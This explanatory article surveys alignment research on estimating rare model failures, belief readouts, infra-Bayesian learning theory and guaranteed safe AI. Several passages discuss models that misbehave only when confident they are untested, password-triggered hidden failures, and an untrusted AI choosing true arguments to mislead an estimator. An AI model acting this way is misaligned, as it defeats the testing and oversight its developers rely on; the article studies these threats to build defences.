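Researchers can't calculate the belief states a language model should have when it reads ordinary text, because they don't know a process that generates natural language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) avoids this problem by adding a known hidden process to realistic text. Jerpelea had a language model write the text while pushing its internal activity in one of eight directions, and the hidden process moved the active direction around a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on this text alone.

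A linear readout recovered the new model's beliefs about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. But the R² was 0.41 in a control model whose training text used the same directions without the ring. Most of the score therefore came from recognizing the directions, and only a small part from information about how the hidden process moves.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for belief states in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model without planting any. Of 13 groups of features that seemed to form a triangle or a similar shape, five passed a test of whether the position within the shape predicts the next token better than any single feature. None of the three random control groups passed. Only one of the five, which seems to represent grammatical person, also had a clear effect when Levinson steered the model with it. Even that group passed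 the test only near the corners of its triangle, not in the interior, where the points would represent uncertainty, so the result is weak support for calling it a belief.

A perfect readout would still leave out the model's goals. Two AI systems could both assign a probability of 4/5 to being in a test, even though only one of them would behave well outside it. In decision theory, an agent picks the action a with the highest value of

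Σ b(s)u(a, s)

where b(s) is its belief in state s and u(a, s) is how much it values taking action a in that state. Computational mechanics is about b, and alignment depends at least as much on u.

Belief readouts could still be useful for safety. If developers could measure how strongly a model believes it is in a test, they could check whether its behavior changes with that belief. Simplex also suggests that the personas in a model's training data act like the different coins, so a prompt shifts the model's beliefs about which persona is writing. The evidence for this comes from toy sources, though, and the theory covers systems that learn to predict. Developers usually then train language models with rewards, which can change what a model does with its beliefs even if the beliefs stay the same.

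## Estimating rare failures without a proof

A model that misbehaves only when it is confident that nobody is testing it may fail on very few inputs, and running the model is a poor way to find those inputs. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of including a failure. If the model passes all million tests, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about three in a million, which is 3,000 times the true rate.

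The mix of inputs may also change after testing. If some inputs are up to 1,000 times as common in deployment as in the tests, the failure rate can be up to 1,000 times as high. A developer who wants the deployment rate to stay below one in a billion therefore has to establish a rate below one in a trillion on the test distribution.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants to calculate how likely rare failures are from a network's parameters instead of counting failures. It doesn't expect to prove the results correct. Its approach, heuristic estimation, treats quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to think they are related, and then revises the estimate.

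### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a simple default. With no information about how two quantities X and Y are related, they estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y. The exact value is

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

so the default amounts to guessing that the covariance is zero.

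Suppose a harmful request gets through only if two filters both miss it, and each filter misses one harmful request in 1,000. If we assume by default that the misses are independent, we estimate that one in a million gets through. Now someone points out that both filters work perfectly in common languages but miss 10% of harmful requests in rare languages, which make up 1% of the total. These misses account for each filter's entire error rate, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%. If we again assume independence within the rare languages, 1% of the harmful requests in those languages get past both filters, which raises the overall estimate to one in 10,000. A further argument might show that the two filters learned the rare languages from the same data and always miss the same requests, which would raise the estimate to one in 1,000.

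When the conditions for a failure really are independent, estimating their probabilities separately takes far fewer samples than observing the failure directly. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so observing it directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Estimating the three probabilities separately would take only about 3 million samples, but the result would be rough because each condition would occur about once.

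Mathematicians have long reasoned this way about prime numbers. About one in ln N of the numbers up to N is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes (primes that differ by two) up to N. Known correlations, such as the fact that x + 2 is odd whenever x is odd, raise this estimate by about 30%. But the same assumption of independence predicts, with probability 1, infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities do not include the chance that someone will notice new structure.

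### How an estimate differs from a proof

A heuristic estimator takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and always returns a number. If there are no arguments, it returns a default value. A proof checker, by contrast, gives a verdict only when it receives a valid proof or disproof.

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. The estimate of a constant should be that constant, and the estimates of two quantities should add up to the estimate of their sum. Given a proof that a quantity is at least zero, its estimate should also be at least zero. Irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate, and neither should repeating or reordering the relevant ones. When no argument connects two quantities, the estimate of their product should be the product of their estimates. These requirements are modest, but in 2022 they knew of no estimator that met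 all of them. Their best attempt sometimes gave probabilities below 0 or above 1.

They also don't expect every valid argument to improve an estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the default estimate of their sum is 0. If A = 1 and B = C = −1, the true sum is −1. A correct proof that A = 1 moves the estimate to 1, further from the truth. Someone who chooses which true arguments to present can usually mislead the estimator, which is a serious problem if the arguments come from an AI system that developers don't trust. A heuristic estimate can be badly wrong even when every argument behind it is valid, which isn't the case for formal verification or for the bound that separation of scales would provide.

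According to *Competing with sampling*, ARC used to have no particular benchmark for judging its methods. It now focuses on whether they can estimate a network's average output more efficiently than random sampling. This change makes progress much easier to measure, but it doesn't show that anyone can satisfy the original six requirements.

### What would make an explanation complete

Interpretability researchers usually want explanations that a person can understand, but the Alignment Research Center does not require this. Its explanations could be as long as the network's list of parameters and just as incomprehensible, provided that an algorithm can use them to estimate what the network does.

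ARC also requires the estimate to be "mechanistic", a term it has not defined formally. Roughly, the estimator has to deduce behavior from the network's structure and may not assume that unexamined inputs resemble examined ones. For example, suppose a network takes n bits as input, the default estimate of its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator gives 100/2ⁿ, which is practically 0 for large n, until it has an argument for why the network outputs 1. This counterintuitive estimate makes sense for a model that may be deceiving its testers, because its behavior in tests is then poor evidence of its behavior elsewhere.

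*AlgZoo* (2026), the Alignment Research Center's collection of tiny trained networks, includes a proposed test of whether an explanation of a network is complete. An outcome with probability 2⁻ᵏ carries k bits of surprise. Researchers add up the surprise in everything the explanation had to check, plus any surprise that remains in the network's performance given the explanation. The explanation is complete if the total is as small as the number of bits of optimization used to select the network.

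The smallest network the researchers describe has 10 parameters and finds the second-largest number in a sequence of two. To explain its accuracy, they checked the signs of all ten parameters and whether four of them were larger than 1 in size (14 bits). They then made four comparisons between coefficients (4 bits) and confirmed that two pairs of coefficients agree to within one part in 2¹¹ (22 bits). These facts total 40 bits and imply the network's error rate of about 1 in 13,000 almost exactly, so hardly any surprise remains. The researchers judge, without measuring, that 40 bits is a plausible match for the optimization involved.

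| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Mechanistic estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Far more efficient |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not competitive as of January 2026 |

In the largest of these networks, the researchers found a neuron that tracks the largest number so far, and others that track the largest number with one entry left out. They used this idea to build a network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy, which most interpretability projects would count as a success. But most of the trained network's other neurons were too densely connected to explain in the same way, and the researchers could not use what they knew to produce a competitive estimate of the trained network's accuracy. They wrote that doing so would be a major breakthrough, so this standard is far from being met for language models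 with billions of parameters.

### Rare outputs of small transformers

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They generated random inputs of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal strings and sequences of English words, and estimated how often a given token would be the model's top prediction. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion). They then selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model only 65,536 (2¹⁶) times, so plain sampling would usually miss the chosen token entirely.

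Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a new distribution that makes the target token more common, then correct for this by weighting each input by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its original probability and q(x) its new one. For example, an input that is 10,000 times as likely under the new distribution counts for 1/10,000 as much.

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts the probabilities at each position in the input separately.
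- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can exploit combinations of tokens.

The other two extrapolate from ordinary inputs and don't need to find any that produce the target.

- Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.
- Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits the model's final internal activity into two uncorrelated parts and presumes that they are independent. Any first part can then go with any second part, so 65,536 runs provide about 4.3 billion artificial samples.

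Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate that is ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one that is ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Penalizing underestimates more heavily is sensible for safety. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, and the methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton first fitted a simple correction to each method's results.

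Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, which beat GLD. GLD was barely better than the baseline that stands in for plain sampling, which always guesses the best constant. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. So the method based on the presumption of independence did worse than methods that search for bad inputs, as developers already do in adversarial training.

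Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because a search can fail completely. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function with a 256-bit output. Finding an input that produces a particular output is infeasible, but treating the output bits as random gives that output a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. The example shows that search isn't always the best method, but it doesn't show that failures of real language models resemble SHA-256.

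A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), found problems with both approaches. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often found no input that produced them and gave an estimate of zero. Methods like QLD tended to overestimate the probabilities of rare events, because they treat uncorrelated quantities as independent. For example, suppose X is +10 or −10 with equal probability on 1% of inputs, Y is +10 or −10 with equal probability on a different 1%, and both are otherwise 0. X and Y are uncorrelated and X + Y never reaches 20, but presuming independence gives that event a probability of 1 in 40,000. The follow-up proposes splitting a rare event into stages, so that a probability of 10⁻⁹ could become a product of nine conditional probabilities of 1/10.

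Wu and Hilton's inputs were also mostly gibberish, because they drew each token independently. A single output token is rarely dangerous, and they point out that developers worry more about long outputs and sequences of actions.

### Beating sampling in wide random networks

ARC's current work is based on a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that every network has a fairly short explanation that lets a mechanistic estimator do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The same explanation must work for many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that simply stating the answer to one question is not enough.

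In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The weights are random and the inputs follow a normal distribution. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network from its weights, without running it on any inputs.

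The average output of a single ReLU unit is easy to calculate without sampling. Suppose the unit outputs 3x + 4y if that is positive and 0 otherwise, where x and y are independent standard normal variables. Then 3x + 4y is normal with mean 0 and variance 9 + 16 = 25, so the average output is 5/√(2π) ≈ 1.99. Estimating this average by sampling would take about 85,000 inputs to get a typical error of 0.01.

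In deeper layers, the inputs to each unit are correlated and no longer normal. Wu and colleagues describe them with statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. All higher orders are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from normal. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the network's inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, up to some maximum order K. Ignoring a higher cumulant generalizes the presumption of independence, because it assumes that a certain kind of relationship among the units is absent.

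Let n be the width of the network and ε² the average squared error that one is willing to accept. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², because each run takes about n² operations and 1/ε² runs are necessary. For any fixed depth, Wu and colleagues proved two results:

- A mechanistic algorithm achieves a squared error of order ε² in time O(n²/ε²), which matches sampling up to a constant factor.
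- If ε² is at most of order 1/n², a faster version takes time O(n/ε²), which beats sampling by a factor of n.

The proofs require polynomial activation functions. The error is an average over random weights, so a particular network could have a much larger error.

The experiments used ReLU networks of width 256. With two hidden layers, the faster algorithms beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000, and with four layers by a factor of 10 to 100. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling when K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. Going from two layers to eight would then raise the bound for K = 4 by a factor of 4⁴ = 256.

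They also tested the algorithm on rare events by changing the last activation function so that each unit output 1 when its input was above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The algorithm estimated probabilities of about two in a million with a relative error below 30%, using as much computation as sampling would need for 5,695 inputs. It beat every alternative they tried for probabilities down to about two in 100 million. Sampling 5,695 inputs is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. These results are the best evidence so far that analyzing a network's weights can reveal failures that testing would miss.

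The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has found comparable algorithms for other random problems. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) covers problems such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas. The methods roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, in every case except the permanent, a quantity similar to the determinant of a matrix. In June 2026, ARC opened a public contest to improve on its estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

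### From random to trained networks

High-order cumulants are mostly small in random networks because the weights have no structure, but deployed networks are trained, which gives their weights structure. The Alignment Research Center expects cumulant propagation to fail even for a network with one hidden layer if the output weights can be arbitrary, because the largest cumulants may then be high-order ones that the algorithm ignores. It reported substantial progress on a different method for the case where gradient descent trains the output weights, but not a full solution.

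ARC ultimately wants developers to train models on these estimates. If a dangerous event is so rare that it never occurs during ordinary training, gradient descent gets no signal to avoid it, but the event's estimated probability could provide one. Wu and colleagues tried a simple form of this by training a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using estimates instead of samples. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than SGD. They suggest this may be because their guarantees cover random networks but not partly trained ones.

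The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to explain trained networks by recording structure as training creates it. Producing the explanation should take no more computation than training itself, so the total would at most roughly double. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) argues that looking only at the finished network would not be enough in the worst case. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights hid a dangerous mechanism in this way, no feasible analysis of them would find it. The biggest gap in the research program is that, as the essay concedes, ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate.

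In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but puts the chance that finding such explanations for neural networks is tractable at below 50%. An explanation that exists would be of little help to a developer who has to rely on an estimate before anyone has found it. As with the two filters, the missing explanation could change the estimate by a factor of a thousand.

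Even a perfect estimate of a model's failure probability depends on the input distribution. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it sees a secret 256-bit password. A random string matches the password with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷, but anyone who knows the password can cause the failure every time. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, and a definition of catastrophe so strict that a model couldn't meet it by accident. Christiano and colleagues note that heuristic arguments can sometimes distinguish 2⁻²⁵⁶ from 2⁻⁵¹², which sampling can't do. For a trained network, however, the estimator would have to detect a risk of 10⁻⁷⁷ while relying on many approximations, each of which could easily introduce a larger error.

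## The learning-theoretic agenda for agents

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims at a general theory of agents, systems that build models of the world and use them to plan toward goals. Kosoy starts by defining what a good AI system should achieve, then tries to prove that some learning algorithm achieves it. Most of the programs so far start instead with a neural network and try to explain or predict what it does.

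In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) compares the role of theory in AI alignment to its role in cryptography. A proof that a protocol is secure reduces the problem to checking the proof's assumptions, though it won't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. Kosoy also argues that experiments are not enough, because without a theory nobody can be confident that the results extend to larger systems or different algorithms.

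### Regret

Suppose a player chooses between two slot machines in each round. One pays 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5, but the player doesn't know which is which. Someone who knew would win 600 on average over 1,000 rounds. If the player's average is 570, the player's regret is 30. In general, the regret over T rounds is

R = TV* − E[total reward]

where V* is the best average reward per round that someone who knew the environment could get.

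A regret bound limits R for every environment in a stated class. If R is at most 10√T, the average loss per round is at most 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million. If R can grow in proportion to T, the learner may never improve. The bound holds even in the worst environment in the class, but within each environment it limits only the average over random outcomes.

If the reward measures what the user wants, a regret bound limits how far the AI falls short of it. In *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations*, a dialogue with kave, Garrett Baker, first author of the later work on susceptibilities, quotes Kosoy's conclusion that "formally proving alignment guarantees takes the form of proving appropriate regret bounds". But nobody knows how to write down a reward that measures what the user wants, so Kosoy wants bounds that also cover systems that have to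 learn it.

### Traps and passwords

A trap is a mistake that the agent can't undo. Suppose an agent must enter one of two rooms, and the door locks behind it forever. In one possible world the left room pays 1 per round and the right room pays nothing, and in the other world the payments are reversed. An agent that goes left has a regret of T after T rounds in the second world. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of T/2 in both worlds. No algorithm can guarantee less, because the agent learns which world it is in only after the door has locked.

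Regret bounds for reinforcement learning usually assume that there are no traps, so the agent can always get from any state to any other. This seriously limits their use for alignment, because the catastrophes that people worry about most are traps. When traps are possible, finding a nearly optimal plan is NP-hard even with a few simple hypotheses, which means that no known algorithm stays fast as the problem grows. One of Kosoy's suggestions is to start from actions that people already know to be safe and use them to discover other safe actions. The regret bound would then be relative only to the best policy the agent could discover this way.

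Even without traps, some environments take an extremely long time to learn. Suppose the agent gets a reward for entering a password of 40 random bits and can try as often as it likes. It will need about 550 billion attempts on average, and each extra bit doubles that number. Yet the environment has a very short description. Kosoy had hoped for a bound under which an agent learns simple environments quickly, and this example rules out the most natural version. A better bound would have to treat the password as chance, separate from the structure an agent can reasonably learn.

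### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A Bayesian agent divides its belief among a set of hypotheses. The usual guarantees assume realizability, meaning that one of the hypotheses is true. If none of them is true, the agent can become confident in a false hypothesis and keep acting on it.

Suppose an agent wins each round of a game by correctly guessing whether its opponent will show heads or tails. The agent assumes that the opponent shows heads with some fixed, unknown probability, so it always guesses the side that has come up more often, or heads if there is a tie. But the opponent has a copy of the agent's program and always shows the other side, so heads and tails come up equally often. After 1,000 rounds, the agent is almost certain that the probability of heads is close to ½ and expects to win about half of the remaining rounds, even though it has lost every round. More data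 won't help, because none of its hypotheses describes an opponent that predicts its guesses.

Adding more hypotheses doesn't solve the problem in general. Kosoy pointed out on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an agent has to compute with all its hypotheses, so it is more complex than any of them and can't fit into its own hypothesis space. Two agents trying to model each other face the same difficulty, which game theorists call the grain of truth problem. Brittany Gelb considers non-realizable environments the most realistic setting because the world is so complex (*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, 2025).

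### Sets of probabilities and worst-case choice

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, allows hypotheses that describe only part of the environment. For example, a hypothesis might specify that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 0.3 and 0.7 and leave everything else open. The agent represents such a hypothesis as a credal set, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares a credal set to a committee in which each member has a different opinion.

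The agent values each option by its lowest expected payoff over the set of probability distributions. If the probability of heads ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 across the set, a bet that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.3, and so is a bet that pays 1 on tails. The two bets together are worth 1, because one of them always pays. That is 0.4 more than the sum of their separate values, and the difference reflects the agent's uncertainty about the probability of heads. A Bayesian who valued the first bet at 0.3 would have to value the second at 0.7, which leaves no difference.

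In the guessing game, an infra-Bayesian agent could use the hypothesis that the opponent may do anything except foresee a coin toss. Under this hypothesis, guessing heads or tails outright has a worst-case value of 0, while tossing a coin to decide guarantees an expected value of ½.

Regret also has to change. Let h(x) be the credal set that the true hypothesis h assigns to option x. Then

V* = maxₓ min_{P in h(x)} E_P[reward]

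so the learner competes with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not which distribution in the set will apply. This makes guarantees possible without a full model of the world, but it also makes them weaker. If the environment is kinder than the worst case, an agent can have no regret and still miss most of the reward it could have had.

New information also needs special treatment. Suppose a warning light comes on half the time in each of two possible worlds. If it stays off, the agent gets a payoff of 1 in world 1 and 0 in world 2. If it comes on, the agent must choose between X and Y.

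| Choice if the light comes on | Reward in world 1 | Reward in world 2 | Worst case of the whole plan | Worst case once the light is on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Before the light comes on, X is the better plan. An agent that forgot about the other branch once the light came on would switch to Y. The infra-Bayesian update keeps the value of the branch that didn't happen as a constant, 0.5 for world 1 and 0 for world 2, so world 2 remains the worst case and the agent sticks to X.

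### The price of pessimism

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In their main test, one of two slot machines pays off 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the player also occasionally loses 1,000 on the better machine. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and instead planned for the worst case.

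When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that initially believed only 1% were had a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. These figures imply that the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse machine almost every time.

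So the title's claim about worst-case robustness holds, but the advantage came from a Bayesian prior that was badly wrong in the dangerous direction. An agent this cautious might also be too unhelpful to use. The result depends on which worlds the designer includes in the set, just as the Bayesian result depends on the prior.

Aryal and colleagues also gave the agent Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second, smaller prize behind. The agent made the best choice at every level of predictor accuracy. However, it already knew the payoffs and the accuracy, so this tested its decision rule, not its ability to learn.

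### Theorems from 2024 to 2026

The main theorems concern bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proves that for a large class of bandits with credal sets, a learner can keep its regret over T rounds to order √T. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to more general problems, including reinforcement learning with finitely many states. Neither paper shows that a computer could run the learner in a reasonable time.

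Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a special case with an efficient algorithm. The options and the outcomes each form a ball, and the reward and the constraints on average outcomes are linear. The simpler version of the algorithm works as follows:

1. Keep a set of average outcomes that seem possible for each option. At the start, this set is very small.
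2. Choose the option with the best worst case over this set. If some option has no possible outcomes yet, try that one.
3. Repeat the choice for n rounds and average the outcomes.
4. If the average is outside the set, enlarge the set to include it. Then return to step 2.

Because the set starts out too small, the learner overestimates how good the worst case is. Either the option does about as well as the learner estimated, or the learner discovers an outcome it had not allowed for. Discoveries can happen only about log n times, and each adds at most about n to the regret. The other blocks of n rounds add about √n each. The total regret over T rounds is roughly n log n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is about T^(2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret over a million rounds is at most about 10,000.

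The better version ends a block as soon as the average is far enough from the set, rather than waiting for n rounds. This reduces the bound to about √T, or 1,000 for a million rounds. GPT-6 Astra found this improvement, working from Kosoy and Pathak's notes. No algorithm can improve on this bound by more than logarithmic factors.

But small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent). This is somewhat discouraging, since the possible probability distributions over any finite list of outcomes form a simplex. In most of the hard cases, finding the best option is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a case where finding the best option is easy given the true hypothesis, but learning is still hard.

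### From regret bounds to a user's values

Kosoy's proposal for using such a theory to align an AI is called Physicalist Superimitation. The AI would pursue the same goals as its user, but more effectively. In outline, it would:

1. consider many hypotheses about the universe and find all the agents in each one;
2. identify the user among them, and discard any hypothesis without exactly one user;
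3. infer the user's goals;
4. choose the policy with the best expected result, judged in each hypothesis by that user's goals.

Finding agents and inferring their goals both require a way to exclude contrived goals. Otherwise, any system, even a rock, could be said to have the goal of doing exactly what it does. Kosoy proposes scoring a system by how well it achieves a goal, minus the complexity of that goal. To identify the user, the AI would look for the agent it had the closest causal contact with when it was first switched on, such as the only person in the room. It would infer goals only from the user's past, which removes the incentive to manipulate the user into wanting something easier.

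The framework is "physicalist" in that its hypotheses describe which computations the universe runs, instead of what the AI will observe. Kosoy wants to prevent the AI from giving itself a special place in the world, which could lead it to conclude that it lives in a simulation built around it. As a side effect, an agent in the original framework could not place negative value on a computation, so the AI would ignore a user's wish that, for example, nobody simulate a suffering mind. Kosoy later called this by far the biggest problem with the framework. LessWrong's index *Infra-Bayesianism* lists a non-monotonic version by Marcus Ogren, from April 2025, meant to remove the constraint.

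Kosoy described the proposal as informal in 2023, and the claim that the AI's beliefs would match the user's rests on a conjecture. The bandit theorems could eventually support the last step, in which the AI has to learn and act well. They don't yet help with finding agents, identifying the user or inferring goals, the steps that would make the AI aligned.

### Kosoy and Baker on singular learning theory

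Kosoy thinks deep learning may already use something close to the right prior, so a theory of deep learning could be another way to find that prior. Kosoy gives this work a low priority because many academics already do it and a breakthrough might make AI more capable before it is safe.

Kosoy considers developmental interpretability, which uses singular learning theory (SLT) to study how structure forms during training, one of the most interesting alignment programs. But Kosoy doubts that phase transitions should be its central subject and would put more emphasis on explaining generalization. That would require extending SLT from ideal Bayesian inference to gradient descent or another practical algorithm, and explaining what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models. Skalse criticized SLT for not explaining this distinction, while Kosoy treats both gaps as open problems.

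Baker finds Kosoy's philosophy insightful but prefers SLT, mainly because infra-Bayesianism rests on many layers of assumptions and nobody had a working example of the agents it describes. In the dialogue with kave, Baker asks for a theory that stays connected to real systems throughout its development. Baker also wants to derive the form of human values from how brains learn, rather than assume that people have utility functions. Baker hopes to treat brains and neural networks as two singular learning systems and prove a limit on how far their values can diverge.

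Kosoy defends using utility functions to model human values. Asking whether an AI is good for us assumes that we have more or less definite values, and an approximate model of them can still be useful. Astronomers similarly refer to the sun's center of mass even though it isn't clear exactly which particles belong to the sun.

Baker's alternative, SLT, also has weaknesses. Baker admits that it has little to offer on reinforcement learning and deals poorly with non-realizable environments, the two subjects of Kosoy's program. Baker's confidence in SLT came partly from an experiment on modular addition by Nina Rimsky and Dmitry Vaintrob, but Vaintrob has since become one of SLT's main critics. Still, Baker was right that SLT would be easier to test. While the first infra-Bayesian agent played slot machines, SLT has led to measurements on language models with billions of parameters.

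The two programs may not have to compete. One reviewer of Kosoy's overview suggested that Solomonoff's ideas about simplicity could connect them, and Troiani and Murfet's later work on Solomonoff probability is a step in that direction.

### Idealized agents and trained networks

A theorem about an idealized agent may be irrelevant to a language model, which learns by gradient descent and may not have a definite set of hypotheses or consistent goals. Supporters of Kosoy's agenda reply that researchers have to work out what to guarantee before they can prove that a system meets the guarantee.

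Traps are the best evidence for this reply. The example of the two rooms shows that no system can, in general, meet the seemingly reasonable requirement that it eventually do as well as if it had known the truth from the start. This applies to language models as much as to any other learner. Regret is also defined by behavior alone, so it applies to a trained network regardless of what happens inside it.

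The positive results don't carry over as easily, because Kosoy and Pathak's bound holds for their algorithm but isn't guaranteed for a network that faces the same problem. Measuring the network's regret in many environments would only test it in those environments. Kosoy and Pathak themselves think existing learning theory is probably insufficient to solve alignment.

Kosoy leaves open whether an aligned AI would use deep learning. If it didn't, its developers would need a new kind of algorithm that can match trained networks. If it did, they would have to show that training produces an agent close enough to the ideal one. That requires an account of gradient descent that is still missing, and that Kosoy also wants from SLT.

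## Proposals for AI with proven safety

Guaranteed safe AI requires developers to show that an AI system is safe before anyone relies on it, either by a proof or by a calculated limit on the probability of harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this name to a family of earlier proposals. Unlike Kosoy's regret bounds, which hold only for particular learning algorithms, the approach could work with any system, even one that nobody can interpret, because the guarantee covers only the effects of what the system does.

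The approach has three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

In one example, an AI system screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. The specification requires the system to reject any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen, and the verifier has to show that the risk from each accepted sequence is below a fixed limit.

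Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide this much confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Conditions can also change after testing, for example if other drivers learn they can drive more aggressively around a self-driving car. To show what theory can add, they note that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade after civil engineers developed a deeper theory.

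They grade versions of each component by how much safety it would provide. The table gives a few points on each scale.

| Component | Weak version | Intermediate version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | None; the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | The intuitions of human judges | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything that people might want, in all contexts |
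| Verifier | Ad hoc tests | Automated search for failures | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

People don't have to understand the proof to rely on it. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one, so people could safely accept a proof from an AI system they don't trust.

### Proving a limit on a network's output

Interval bounds are one of the simplest ways to prove something about a neural network. The method starts with a range of values for each input and works out, layer by layer, the range that each unit's output must lie in. Consider a small network of two ReLU units with inputs x and y between 0 and 1 and the output

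relu(x − y) + relu(y − x)

The proof has three steps:

1. Both x − y and y − x lie between −1 and 1.
2. Each relu turns negative values into 0, so each term lies between 0 and 1.
3. The sum therefore lies between 0 and 2.

This proves that the output never exceeds 2 for any of infinitely many inputs, which testing could not do. But the true maximum is 1, because the network computes the distance between x and y. The method adds two maximums that can't occur together. The first term reaches 1 only when x = 1 and y = 0, and the second term is then 0. The verifier can therefore certify this network against a specification that allows outputs up to 3, but not against one that allows outputs only up to 1.5, even though the network satisfies both.

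The error grows with the size of the network. Suppose four inputs go in pairs into two copies of this network, and the outputs of those copies go into a third. The true maximum is still 1, but the bound is now 4. The bound doubles with every further layer of copies, so after ten layers it is 1,024.

Splitting the problem into cases gives tighter bounds. Halving the ranges of x and y gives four cases, and the method proves a limit of 1 in each. For example, when x is at least ½ and y is at most ½, y − x is never positive, so the second term is 0. But the number of cases doubles with each input that is split. A 28 × 28 grayscale image has 784 inputs, so splitting them all would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ cases, or about 10²³⁶. Practical verifiers split only where it helps most and track some relationships between units, but exact verification is still NP-hard for ReLU networks.

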